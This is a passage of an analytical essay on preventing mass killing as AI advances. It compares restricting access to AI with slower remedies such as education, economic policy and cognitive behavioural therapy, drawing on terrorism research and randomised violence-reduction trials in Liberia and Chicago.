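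People can plausibly restrict access to dangerous AI far more than they can reduce the number of would-be killers. A company could conceivably limit a model to a thousandth of its users, but nobody has suggested a school system or health service that would cut the number of would-be killers a thousandfold. Bengio writes in his FAQ that reducing access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. The formula gives broadly similar results if would-be killers lose access at the same rate as everyone else. With 8,000 willing people, a thousandfold cut in access would make an attack about 690 times less likely in the middle row of the table. In the last row, it would reduce the yearly chance from near certainty to 0.8%, which is about 125 times less.

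### Slow remedies and fast technology

Even an effective root-cause response could come too late. The UN plan says that results may not appear quickly and calls on governments to be patient. A three-year-old who enters a better nursery school today will turn 18 in about 15 years. The Palm Springs bomber was 25, and anyone who will be 25 at the end of 2036 is already 15 and has finished most of his schooling. Nearly all potential attackers aged 25 or older over the next ten years have therefore already left the classrooms where the plan would start.

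AI changes much faster. In his FAQ, written after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Bengio was 95% confident that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years. A child who was three in 2023 will turn 18 in 2038, well into the second half of that period. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's laboratory trial alone. The AI system that a school reform was meant to make safer would have several successors before the reform finished its first year.

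Moral bioenhancement faces a worse delay because it does not exist yet. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding and applying such techniques would take "quite possibly too much time". Their proposal also depends on the scientific progress that worries them. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that faster science could endanger humanity but might also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that insisting on moral enhancement first could therefore delay it. Persson and Savulescu say that they never wanted to halt other research, only to direct some of it towards making people better, which answers the charge of inconsistency but does not shorten the delay.

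Disagreement between governments adds further delay. Saul reports that the counter-terrorism text the General Assembly adopted in July 2026 was essentially the 2023 text, because governments could not agree on changes. The text does ask countries to consider measures against terrorists' use of AI, but the next review is due in 2029, and a three-year cycle is too slow for a technology that can change substantially in six months.

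Help for adults could work faster, because a mentor, a counsellor or a programme for people leaving a violent group can start with someone who is already angry, and might make a difference within weeks or months. The trials of therapy with violent young men are useful evidence because they measured how participants behaved afterwards. But the people offering help have to find those who need it, and they will not know to look for a lone attacker who has told nobody about his plans.

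Restrictions can give the slower remedies time to work and make them more useful. In the last row of the table, halving the number of willing people leaves a 98% chance of an attack within a year. If restrictions first reduced each person's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the yearly risk would fall to 55%, and halving the group would then reduce it to 33%. A government relying on better schools therefore has a strong reason to keep weapons difficult to make at least until the children have grown up.

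## Education, poverty, inequality and terrorism

Better schools and higher incomes can reduce the number of would-be killers only if poverty and lack of education help to create them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians assumed that they do. "We fight against poverty because hope is an answer to terror," President George W. Bush told a development summit in Mexico six months later. Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found very little evidence of such a link and concluded that any connection was "indirect, complicated and probably quite weak".

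Most of this research concerns members of organisations that want political change, not people who want everyone dead. It also mixes evidence about individuals with evidence about countries, and the two can support different conclusions. For example, terrorists could be richer than their neighbours even if most of them came from poor countries.

### Are terrorists poorer than their neighbours?

Krueger and Malečková used biographies of 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite organisation, who died between 1982 and 1994. An Israeli researcher had collected the biographical details from Hezbollah's weekly newspaper. They compared the fighters with 120,796 people aged 15 to 38 in a Lebanese household survey from 1996.

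| | Hezbollah fighters | Lebanese aged 15–38 |
|---|---|---|
| Living in poverty | 28% | 33% |
| Attended secondary school or university | 47% | 38% |
| Lived in Beirut | 42% | 13% |
| Average age | 22 | 26 |

The difference in education is statistically significant, but the difference in poverty is not, partly because the newspaper gave enough information about only 50 of the fighters. Beirut is richer and better educated than the rest of Lebanon, so Krueger and Malečková made a second comparison using only Beirut and the mainly Shiite districts. In that comparison, a fall of 30 percentage points in the poverty rate was associated with 15% more participation in Hezbollah, and an equal rise in secondary schooling with 8% more. Both effects are small, but they are in the opposite direction to the one Bush suggested.

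The data have other weaknesses. Most of the fighters died in activities such as attacks on military posts, and only three in suicide bombings, so many people would call them guerrillas rather than terrorists. The survey included women, and the newspaper may have written more about some fighters than others.

But other groups show a similar pattern. Krueger and Malečková listed 27 Israeli Jews involved in attacks on Palestinians in the early 1980s and found teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot among them. *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) covers all 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks on Israeli targets between September 2000 and 2006. About 20% had studied at a university or college, compared with 8% of all Palestinians. The attackers' youth might explain some of that gap, but an earlier study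 of Palestinian bombers found them better educated even after allowing for age and region.

Support for violence did not fall with education either. In a December 2001 poll of Palestinian adults, 86% of those with secondary schooling supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 72% of those who could not read. The unemployed were less supportive than merchants, farmers and professionals. The poll was taken during a national conflict, and large majorities of every group supported such attacks, so it is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

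Jihadists in Western countries appear to be an exception to the pattern of educated terrorists. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, gathered the names of 265 people who had plotted or carried out attacks in the West, nearly all before the end of 2006. They found evidence of university study for only 33 of them. The 38 others whose occupations they could find all had non-professional jobs, and about a fifth of the whole group had a criminal background. This exception matters here because many of the lone attackers discussed earlier also lived in rich democracies.

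### What recruiters look for

Terrorist organisations reject some volunteers. Nasra Hassan, a UN relief worker, interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates in the late 1990s. A Hamas leader told her that the group's biggest problem was "the hordes of young men who beat on our doors". The groups generally turned away applicants under 18 and men whose families depended on their wages.

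*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) models this selection mathematically. In the model, people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer, since they have less to gain from ordinary work, but the organisation picks the most able volunteers. Researchers who studied only the attackers would find them well educated, even if poverty and bad schools had produced most of the volunteers.

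An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 900 people with little schooling and 100 graduates volunteer for an organisation that wants 50 attackers and prefers graduates. All 50 attackers will be graduates, although nine in ten volunteers are not. Now suppose the economy improves and new jobs draw away 80 of the graduates and half of the others. The organisation still has more volunteers than it needs and launches as many attacks as before, but only 20 of its 50 attackers are graduates.

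The Palestinian data fit this account. Benmelech and colleagues compared each attacker's background and target with the unemployment rate in the attacker's home district over the previous three months. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 1.4-point rise in the probability that the attacker had some higher education, and a 0.8-point rise in the probability of previous involvement in terrorism. Attackers from districts with high unemployment were also more likely to strike large cities, but higher unemployment was not associated with more attacks.

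Measuring unemployment before the attack makes it less likely that the attack itself caused the unemployment, for example by provoking a curfew. The study could not rule out lasting differences between districts as an explanation, because it had too few attackers to compare each district only with itself over time. Nearly half the attackers came from Nablus and Jenin.

The good education of Hezbollah's fighters is weak evidence about who would attack alone, because lone attackers don't have to get past a recruiter. If the wish to kill were more common among people with poor prospects, organisations' records might not show it at all, because recruiters could have turned those people away.

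AI might also make recruiters less selective, because an organisation that could give anyone expert advice would have less reason to prefer graduates. If weapons were also cheap, the organisation might use all 1,000 volunteers in the example. An economic recovery that halved the number of volunteers would then halve the number of attackers. In that case, reducing unemployment would prevent more attacks than it seems to have prevented among the Palestinians.

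### Why so many engineers?

Gambetta and Hertog also studied 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 69% had been to university or college, whereas about 12% of young people in the Arab world enrolled in higher education in the 1980s. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. Another 14 had studied medicine and seven the sciences.

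Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that terrorist groups recruited engineers for technical skills such as bomb-making. A few specialists usually make the bombs, and many of Hamas's engineers were managers. The Irish Republican Army and the Basque separatists of ETA did great damage although most of their members had little education. Recruiters seemed to care more about trust, and one jihadist training manual calls for discipline, patience and caution. Although AI can supply technical knowledge, it can't make a recruit trustworthy or patient.

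Gambetta and Hertog instead combine two explanations, one of which is disappointment. Engineering is a prestigious subject in the Middle East, and governments there encouraged students to see themselves as the builders of a modern nation. When economic development faltered from the 1970s onwards, many of them could not find work that matched their training. Saudi Arabia was the exception. Engineers there had good job prospects, and only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject is known were engineers. If Saudi militants had been as likely to be engineers as the other militants, the chance of finding so few would have been about one in 800, by a simple calculation that is not from the paper.

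The other explanation is temperament. Engineers were also overrepresented among Western jihadists, who had not faced the same collapse in graduate careers, but were almost absent from violent left-wing groups. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering attracts more people who like clear answers and an orderly society. In a 1984 survey of male American academics, 46% of engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11% of social scientists. The survey is weaker evidence than the Saudi exception, because American professors are very different from Egyptian militants, and a later survey of 16 mostly Western countries found a much smaller difference.

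Neither explanation implies that engineers are dangerous. Hardly any become militants, so a government that treated engineers as suspects would have the same problem with false alarms as Bostrom's surveillance system. The more useful lesson is that education can raise expectations that the economy fails to meet.

### Poor countries and unfree countries

Krueger and Malečková compared the countries of origin of people who carried out significant international terrorist attacks between 1997 and 2002. When they adjusted only for population, people from the poorest quarter of countries carried out about twice as many attacks as people from the richest quarter. (This ratio and the next are calculated from their published coefficients.) The difference disappeared when they also adjusted for civil liberties. At a given level of income, people from countries with extensive civil liberties carried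 out about a fifth as many attacks as people from countries with few. Illiteracy made no significant difference.

International attacks are a minority, though: one database recorded 240 in 2003, against 1,536 domestic ones. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2004) covered both kinds by using a company's ratings of terrorist risk in 186 countries. Countries with twice the income of others had risk ratings about 11% lower on average, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Abadie controlled for political rights, the number and size of language groups, and geography. Income inequality and average years of schooling were not significant either.

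Terrorism risk was highest in countries with intermediate levels of political freedom, perhaps because a government in transition can no longer crush its opponents but can't yet satisfy them. The freest countries had lower risk, and some very repressive ones had lower risk still, including North Korea, which had the lowest rating of all. Ćirković wants to prevent mass killing by opposing totalitarianism, but Abadie's results suggest that the years after a dictatorship falls may be the riskiest.

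Terrorism also makes countries poorer, which could create a link between poverty and terrorism even if poverty did not cause terrorism. Abadie therefore used only the differences in income predicted by how much of each country lies far from the sea. This method depends on distance from the sea affecting terrorism only through income, which is debatable because remote land borders might also help smugglers and armed groups. The estimates showed no significant effect of income on terrorism, but they were imprecise because distance from the sea predicted income rather weakly.

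Both studies may miss part of income's effect on terrorism. If countries tend to become freer as they grow richer, and free countries have less terrorism, then growth reduces terrorism indirectly. Comparing equally free countries leaves out that effect. The findings are good evidence that poverty does not directly drive people to terrorism in large numbers, but development could still make a difference over several decades.

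### When schooling helps and when it doesn't

An average across all countries could also hide opposite effects in different countries. *Great Expectations and Hard Times* (Brockhoff, Krieger and Meierrieks, 2012) grouped 133 countries by their economic, political and demographic conditions and examined domestic terrorism from 1984 to 2007. More primary education was associated with more terrorism where growth was slow and rights were poorly protected, while more university education was associated with less terrorism where conditions were better.

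Their explanation is that education gives people more to lose from violence, but only if they can use it, through a good job and a vote. Graduates with neither can see more clearly what has gone wrong, and may expect to gain more than most people from overturning the system.

The first Palestinian uprising fits the idea that worsening economic prospects lead to violence, but the second does not. Between 1982 and 1988, the number of Palestinian men in the workforce with at least 12 years of schooling doubled, and graduates' wages fell by about 30% in the last three years of that period. The first uprising began in December 1987. The second began in September 2000, after several years of falling unemployment, and in a February 2000 poll more than half of Palestinians were optimistic about their economic future.

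One of Brockhoff and colleagues' results concerns primary schools and the other universities, so they do not show that the same school reform has opposite effects in rich and poor countries. Record-keeping could also matter, since a country where more people can read may have more newspapers and therefore more attacks on record. In *More Education = Less Terrorism?*, Krieger and Meierrieks advise governments to improve economic and political conditions along with the schools, since education alone could sometimes make terrorism worse.

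What schools teach matters as well as how many children attend. Krueger and Malečková note that some religious schools in Pakistan deliberately trained pupils for extremist movements, so extra years in those schools would have done more harm than good.

Development aid might improve conditions outside the classroom, but Abadie doubts that it reduces terrorism, at least in the short run (*Rich terrorist, poor terrorist*, 2008). The evidence for redistribution is somewhat stronger. Brockhoff and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Krieger and Meierrieks, that linked terrorism to poor redistribution and limited economic participation. But countries that redistribute income well often have capable governments and effective police too, so it is hard to tell how much redistribution itself reduces terrorism.

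The evidence on inequality is mixed. Abadie found no significant link with terrorism across countries. Benmelech and colleagues found that greater inequality in the Palestinian districts was associated with older and more experienced suicide attackers and with attacks on larger cities, but they had only a crude measure of income. Verkoren (2026), in *Tackling the Drivers of Terrorism*, argues that poverty alone does not cause political violence, but that exclusion and unequal chances create a sense of injustice that extremists can exploit. She considers politics the main cause and recommends negotiation, as with the Irish Republican Army. Negotiation can work with people who want something a government could give them, but a government has nothing to offer a person who wants humanity to end.

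Ordinary murder is more clearly linked to inequality than terrorism is. Criminologists have often found higher murder rates in countries where incomes are less equal, although Krueger and Malečková point out that studies usually find that violent crime does not depend on people's job opportunities. Reducing inequality might therefore save more lives by preventing ordinary murders than by preventing terrorism. It is harder to say whether it would also prevent mass killings by lone attackers. Some lone attackers resemble murderers with a personal grudge more than members of Hezbollah, but most mass killings are unlike the typical murder, which is a brief, local act that takes no preparation.

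### Does education make attackers more capable?

Schooling may reduce the number of people who want to commit mass murder (N in the formula at the start of the argument) but raise the chance that an attempt succeeds (s). If a reform halved N but tripled s, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by half. Brockhoff and colleagues list this greater chance of success among the ways education could promote terrorism, since a better-educated attacker is more likely to carry out an attack and escape.

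The worry that education could give people dangerous skills applies mainly to advanced technical education. The UN plan gives priority to children between three and eight, who are not taught subjects such as virology. Teaching more people to read could help some of them acquire such skills later, but so could almost anything else that makes them more capable.

If AI made everyone equally able to carry out an attack, an extra year at university would no longer raise anyone's chance of success. Education would then affect only motive, so schooling that made people less violent would reduce the danger.

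That day has not arrived, and AI may make the problem worse first. As long as people with some training in biology get more out of AI than complete novices do, education will add to the danger both through what it teaches and by helping people get more out of AI.

Low unemployment seems to have kept the most capable potential Palestinian attackers out of terrorism. If AI could make any volunteer as capable as a graduate, keeping graduates out would no longer help much unless the total number of volunteers also fell.

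### Could AI create new grievances?

AI might also make more people want to commit violence, even if they never use AI. The argument, which came up briefly among the proposals that mention AI, is that jobs disappear and wealth collects in a few companies. Meanwhile, officials, insurers and armies increasingly let software shape decisions that affect people's lives, so someone who loses a benefit or a relative may find no person who clearly made the decision. Laws, courts and retraining schemes change too slowly to help. People with nobody to hold responsible may then attack whoever is within reach, such as an executive, a local politician or the staff of a data centre.

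Three incidents in April 2026 seem to support this. A 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was reportedly carrying a list of the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". In Ontario, California, a warehouse worker allegedly started a fire that caused an estimated $500 million in damage.

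None of the three cases is a good example of violence over jobs lost to AI. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that the race to build AI would probably lead to human extinction. The shooting in Indianapolis followed a local dispute about a building. The warehouse worker complained about his pay and did not mention AI.

The historical examples link violence more clearly to lost work, but they involve much less killing. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers whose trade was threatened by new machines, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. They mostly attacked machines rather than people. Violence against machinery seems to have declined after governments introduced regulation and welfare, although historians disagree about this.

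Grievances based on false beliefs can cause damage. In 2020, people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain after false stories linked 5G networks to COVID-19. Distributing AI's profits more fairly would do nothing about such grievances.

The larger difficulty is that hundreds of millions of people worry about AI's effects on their work and lives, but only a handful are suspected of violence because of it. The argument is that grievance makes violence possible but isn't enough to cause it, which is reasonable but hard to test. Opinion polls don't help much. After the health insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024, 41% of American voters under 30 told pollsters the killing was at least somewhat acceptable, but hardly any of them went on to attack anyone.

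Research on terrorism better supports a narrower claim about disappointed graduates. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate about half of junior office jobs in fields such as law, finance and technology within one to five years. Many young people would then have an education that didn't lead to the career they expected, much like the engineers Gambetta and Hertog studied.

The engineers also lived under governments that suppressed peaceful opposition, which Gambetta and Hertog consider crucial to the engineers' turn to violence. Graduates in a democracy can instead vote, strike or sue. If the comparison holds, violence over AI should be more common among people who have lost promising careers than among those who were always poor, and worst where governments suppress peaceful protest. Researchers could test both predictions as people lose jobs to AI.

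## Therapy trials with violent young men

Better schools and job markets take years to have an effect, and the evidence that they reduce terrorism is mixed. A course of therapy can take eight weeks, and researchers have tested it on violent men in randomised trials. The strongest case for health measures comes from a trial in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017, *Reducing Crime and Violence*) used lotteries to give criminally active men cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a cash grant, both or neither. CBT teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently.

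### Eight weeks of therapy and $200

Liberia's civil wars had ended in 2003. Recruiters went to places in Monrovia known for crime, such as drug-dealing spots and abandoned buildings, approached about 1,500 men and signed up 999. The men were 25 on average, and 38% had belonged to an armed group. Most sold drugs or stole part-time, and they regularly got into fights with each other, their neighbours and the police.

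As far as the researchers knew, Liberia had no counselling psychologists. A local nonprofit trained its own facilitators, most of them former fighters or criminals who had been through one of its earlier programmes. Groups of 20 men met three times a week for three to four hours, and the facilitators visited them at home or at work on other days. The men practised controlling their anger, planning ahead and living as ordinary members of society, including by changing how they dressed and visiting banks and supermarkets. Armies and gangs use similar techniques to turn recruits into fighters, and the nonprofit designed the course to reverse that process.

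When the therapy ended, the researchers surprised all 999 men with a second lottery for a $200 grant, about three months' wages. Therapy and cash together cost $530 per man, including administration.

The main outcome was an index of seven kinds of antisocial behaviour: selling drugs, stealing, fighting, carrying a weapon, getting arrested, aggression and abusing a partner. The table gives the difference from the men who received neither treatment, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the men varied). A minus sign means less antisocial behaviour.

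| | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports the ten-year results, based on interviews with 833 of the men. Another 103 had died. The effect of a quarter of a standard deviation is substantial in practice, as the men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the untreated men.

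After one year, only the combination of therapy and cash still had a statistically significant effect. Cash without therapy did not reduce antisocial behaviour. It raised the men's incomes for only a few months, and then most of the small businesses they had started failed because of theft, bad weather, illness or seizure by the authorities. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the grant helped the men pay for food and somewhere to sleep while they practised their new way of life, until it became a habit. If they are right, a few follow-up sessions might have the same effect for less money, but the trial did not test that.

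By the tenth year, therapy alone had nearly as large an effect as therapy with cash, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The effect of therapy alone just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). The evidence is therefore firmer for the combination, but the case that cash is necessary is weaker than it looked after one year. Almost all of the 30 scholars who made forecasts before the follow-up had expected therapy alone to have no effect by then.

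Nearly all the benefit came from the quarter of the men who had behaved worst at the start. Their antisocial behaviour fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy alone and by 1.25 with therapy and cash.

The results depend on the men's own reports. During the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know each of 240 men and then judged whether he had been stealing, gambling, smoking marijuana or sleeping rough. Their judgments matched the men's survey answers about 80% of the time, and treated men were no more likely than the others to have hidden something. The check is reassuring about theft but did not cover violence. The index did not include killing, and neither treatment reduced deaths among the men themselves.

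### Mixed results in Chicago

Chicago's Becoming a Man programme gives teenage boys an hour of group sessions a week at school. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man*, most American homicides begin as arguments that get out of hand. The counsellors therefore teach boys to slow down. For example, a boy who thinks a stranger is scowling at him learns to ask what a camera would have seen.

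In two early trials described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, arrests for violent crime fell by 45–50% during the programme, but the effect shrank soon after it ended. Two later trials found no significant benefit. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combines all four trials, which included 9,804 young people, and describes two as apparently beneficial, one as mixed and one as apparently harmful. Across the four, violent-crime arrests fell by 19% to 37%, depending on the method of calculation, and only the higher figure was statistically significant. The evaluators could not explain why the results differed, and the most obvious explanations did not fit their data.

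READI Chicago worked with adults in much greater danger, offering men 18 months of paid work along with CBT. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the program with 2,456 men. More than a third of the men had already been shot, and on average they had 17 previous arrests. Over the next 20 months, for every 100 men in the control group, there were 11 incidents in which one of them was shot or killed.

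The main outcome, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly (p = 0.26). One of its three components, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three components. Arrests for other serious violence rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) notes that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the programme and reduced the size of the study.

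The programme did better with men referred by community outreach workers. In that group, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the men were victims of such attacks 43% less often. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But the outreach workers often left out men who they thought weren't ready to change, which may partly explain why the programme worked better for the men they chose.

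A third Chicago programme, Choose to Change, combined six months of group therapy with a mentor who spent about eight hours a week with each young person. *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,074 participants. Young people who were offered a place were 23% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime within two years, and after four years they were still less likely to have been arrested at all. The total number of arrests did not fall significantly, so the programme may have kept some people from ever being arrested while doing little for those who were arrested repeatedly.

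Taken together, the trials are good evidence that therapy can reduce ordinary violence among people at high risk of it, but poor evidence that any particular programme will work in a new place.

### Would therapy work on a would-be mass killer?

Teaching people to slow down makes sense when a killing follows an insult within a minute, but less so when someone has spent months preparing a weapon. That person has already had plenty of time to think and has decided to go ahead.

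Therapy could even make someone planning a mass attack more capable of carrying it out. In Liberia, the men who received both treatments scored higher on a measure of patience and planning after ten years. Looking further ahead gives a thief a reason to stop stealing. But Amodei suspects that most disturbed loners lack the patience for a biological attack, so a course that taught them patience without changing what they wanted might remove an obstacle. A therapist who knew about the plan would presumably address the wish to kill first, but the attacker has good reason to keep the plan secret.

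The Liberian course tried to change how the men saw themselves, which is the part most relevant to an ideological killer. The ten-year follow-up found no clear change in their identity or values, although these are hard to measure.

People who want to end humanity are also much harder to find than thieves, because they have no known gathering places. Recruiters in Monrovia could go where criminals gathered, and READI could use arrest records. Even so, only 55% of the men offered a place in READI attended at least one day.

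Still, some lone attackers have a lot in common with the men in these trials. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone with 2,108 members of the public in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The attackers were more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, poor self-control and escalating anger. CBT might help people like that. It is less likely to help a patient, sober person with no criminal record, who may also be better able to carry out a complicated attack.

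### Mental illness, crisis and isolation

If mental illness caused much terrorism, psychiatric care would be an obvious way to prevent it. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) reviewed 73 groups of terrorists and estimated that 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives. Its estimate for the general population was 29%. All the studies had a high risk of bias, and many relied on news and court reports, which can leave out an illness that nobody thought relevant. The review is still evidence against the idea that most terrorists are mentally ill, but it does not show that they are healthier than other people.

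Lone attackers may be different. Clemmow and colleagues found more diagnosed disorders among them than among the public. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study in which 8% of lone terrorists had schizophrenia, 2% had delusional disorder and 2.5% were autistic. All three rates were higher than those among members of terrorist groups or in the general population. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, an overview of several research reviews, recommends studying different kinds of terrorist separately.

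But even a real difference would be almost useless for prediction. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be mass killer, 8% of those killers have schizophrenia, and 1% of everyone else does. (Only the 8% comes from a study.) A person with schizophrenia would then be eight times as likely as average to be a would-be killer, but 999,992 of every million people with the illness would not be one. Treating them all as suspects would harm many sick people and might discourage them from seeing a doctor. *A Moving Target*, an article for doctors about gun deaths, points out that people with mental illness are more likely to be victims of violence than to commit it.

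Crisis has the same limitation, because plenty of people go through crises and other troubles without hurting anyone. The lone attackers were more likely than the public to have recently lost a job or gone through some other crisis, but members of the public reported more troubles overall, including bereavement, money problems and disrespect. Part of that difference may come from the method. The public answered a questionnaire about their own lives, while the information about the attackers came from an existing dataset that could easily have missed a broken promise or an unpaid bill.

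The evidence on isolation is harder to use. *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters* covers all 123 people who, according to one database, carried out public mass shootings in the United States from 2000 to 2024, and compares the isolated attackers with the others. This comparison can show how isolation affects an attacker, but not whether mass shooters are lonelier than other people, because it includes only mass shooters.

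### Threat assessment and crisis support

Threat assessment is a narrower measure that starts with someone who has already worried another person, for example by talking about an attack. In a common method called structured professional judgement, an assessor works through a list of risk factors supported by research and considers which ones matter in this case. The assessor also looks for things that might hold the person back, such as a job, children or a family that disapproves of violence. The aim is to decide what would make an attack less likely, so a factor that is useless for screening a whole population can still be important. Losing a job predicts almost nothing by itself, but it may matter a great deal to a man who has been collecting weapons and blames his employer.

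Many attackers give warnings. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* describes a dataset of 171 public mass shootings in the United States between 1999 and 2024 in which there was evidence of warning behaviour. There have therefore been many chances to intervene, but because the researchers chose cases with warnings, the dataset can't be used to estimate what share of attackers give them.

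However, someone has to report the warning, and the relatives who noticed the experiments before the Palm Springs bombing didn't report them. Not every threat is serious, either. In Clemmow and colleagues' survey, 7.8% of the public had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and about 13% of those asked directly said they had expressed a desire to hurt others.

Crisis support avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to identify the killer. A counsellor can help someone through a divorce or job loss whether or not that person is dangerous, and nearly everyone who gets help will benefit in ordinary ways. A crisis may finally push someone who already has violent beliefs to act, so timely help could prevent an attack without changing those beliefs. This is a reasonable inference from studies of attackers, not a trial result.

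### The trial that nobody can run

None of the therapy trials measured mass killing, because it is too rare. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's effect at the usual 5% level of significance. For a rare outcome, a standard formula gives the number of people they need in each of two equal groups:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people with the outcome in the untreated group, p₂ is the share in the treated group, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. If the treatment halves the outcome, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ p₁. The figures below come from applying the formula to mass killing, not from any of the trials.

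| Share of untreated people with the outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million |

The last row uses Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual. The untreated group would contain about 47 people who wanted to destroy civilisation, and the treated group about 24. Giving 47 million people therapy and cash at the Liberian price would cost about $25 billion. If only half of the people offered treatment turned up, roughly as in READI, the number who wanted to destroy civilisation would fall by a quarter instead of a half, and each group would need about 220 million people.

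Even this assumes that asking people would reveal who wanted to destroy civilisation. Counting attempts would be more reliable, but attempts are rarer still. With the invented values used earlier, there would be ten a year worldwide. Even with half of humanity in each group, researchers would have to wait more than nine years for an answer.

Better screening would greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. If researchers could find a population in which one person in 1,000 was a would-be mass killer, the trial would need 94,000 people in total. That is still about 38 times as many as READI enrolled, and nobody knows how to find such a population.

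Deradicalisation programmes, which try to persuade extremists to give up violence, have a milder version of the same problem. If 5% of participants would return to terrorism without the programme, a trial would need about 900 people in each group to detect whether it halved that rate, and few programmes are that large. They also tend to attract people who already want to leave, so a low rate of reoffending may be due more to who joined than to what the programme did. The few rigorous evaluations do not provide a reliable estimate of how many attacks these programmes prevent. There is even less evidence about people who act alone and have no group to leave.

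Researchers therefore have to infer the effect on mass killing from more common kinds of violence. This is a large extrapolation, because a treatment can affect one kind of violence and not another, even in the same men. In Liberia, therapy alone had halved theft ten years later but had not reduced the abuse of partners. A 50% fall in robberies is no reason to expect mass murder to fall by 50%, but it does make a smaller fall more believable.

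### Worth the money anyway

A government can decide whether to pay for therapy based on its effect on ordinary crime, without knowing its effect on mass killing. Blattman and colleagues estimate that each man who received therapy and cash in Liberia committed at least 200 fewer thefts and robberies over ten years, at a cost of less than $3 per crime prevented. They assumed that the effect was stable because they had no data for most of that period.

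The estimates for Chicago are also favourable. Becoming a Man costs about $1,850 per participant a year and returns $2 to $10 in social benefits for every dollar spent, although the margin of error often includes no benefit. The estimate for READI is $4 to $18, mainly because shootings do so much harm that preventing a few justifies the cost of a lot of therapy.

These returns justify treating men who are already violent, but not treating everyone in the hope of reaching a future mass killer. Even in Monrovia, where all the men were recruited as high-risk, three-quarters got almost nothing out of the treatment. A programme for violent men would reach some potential lone attackers, because some have criminal records, but would miss those who have never been in trouble.
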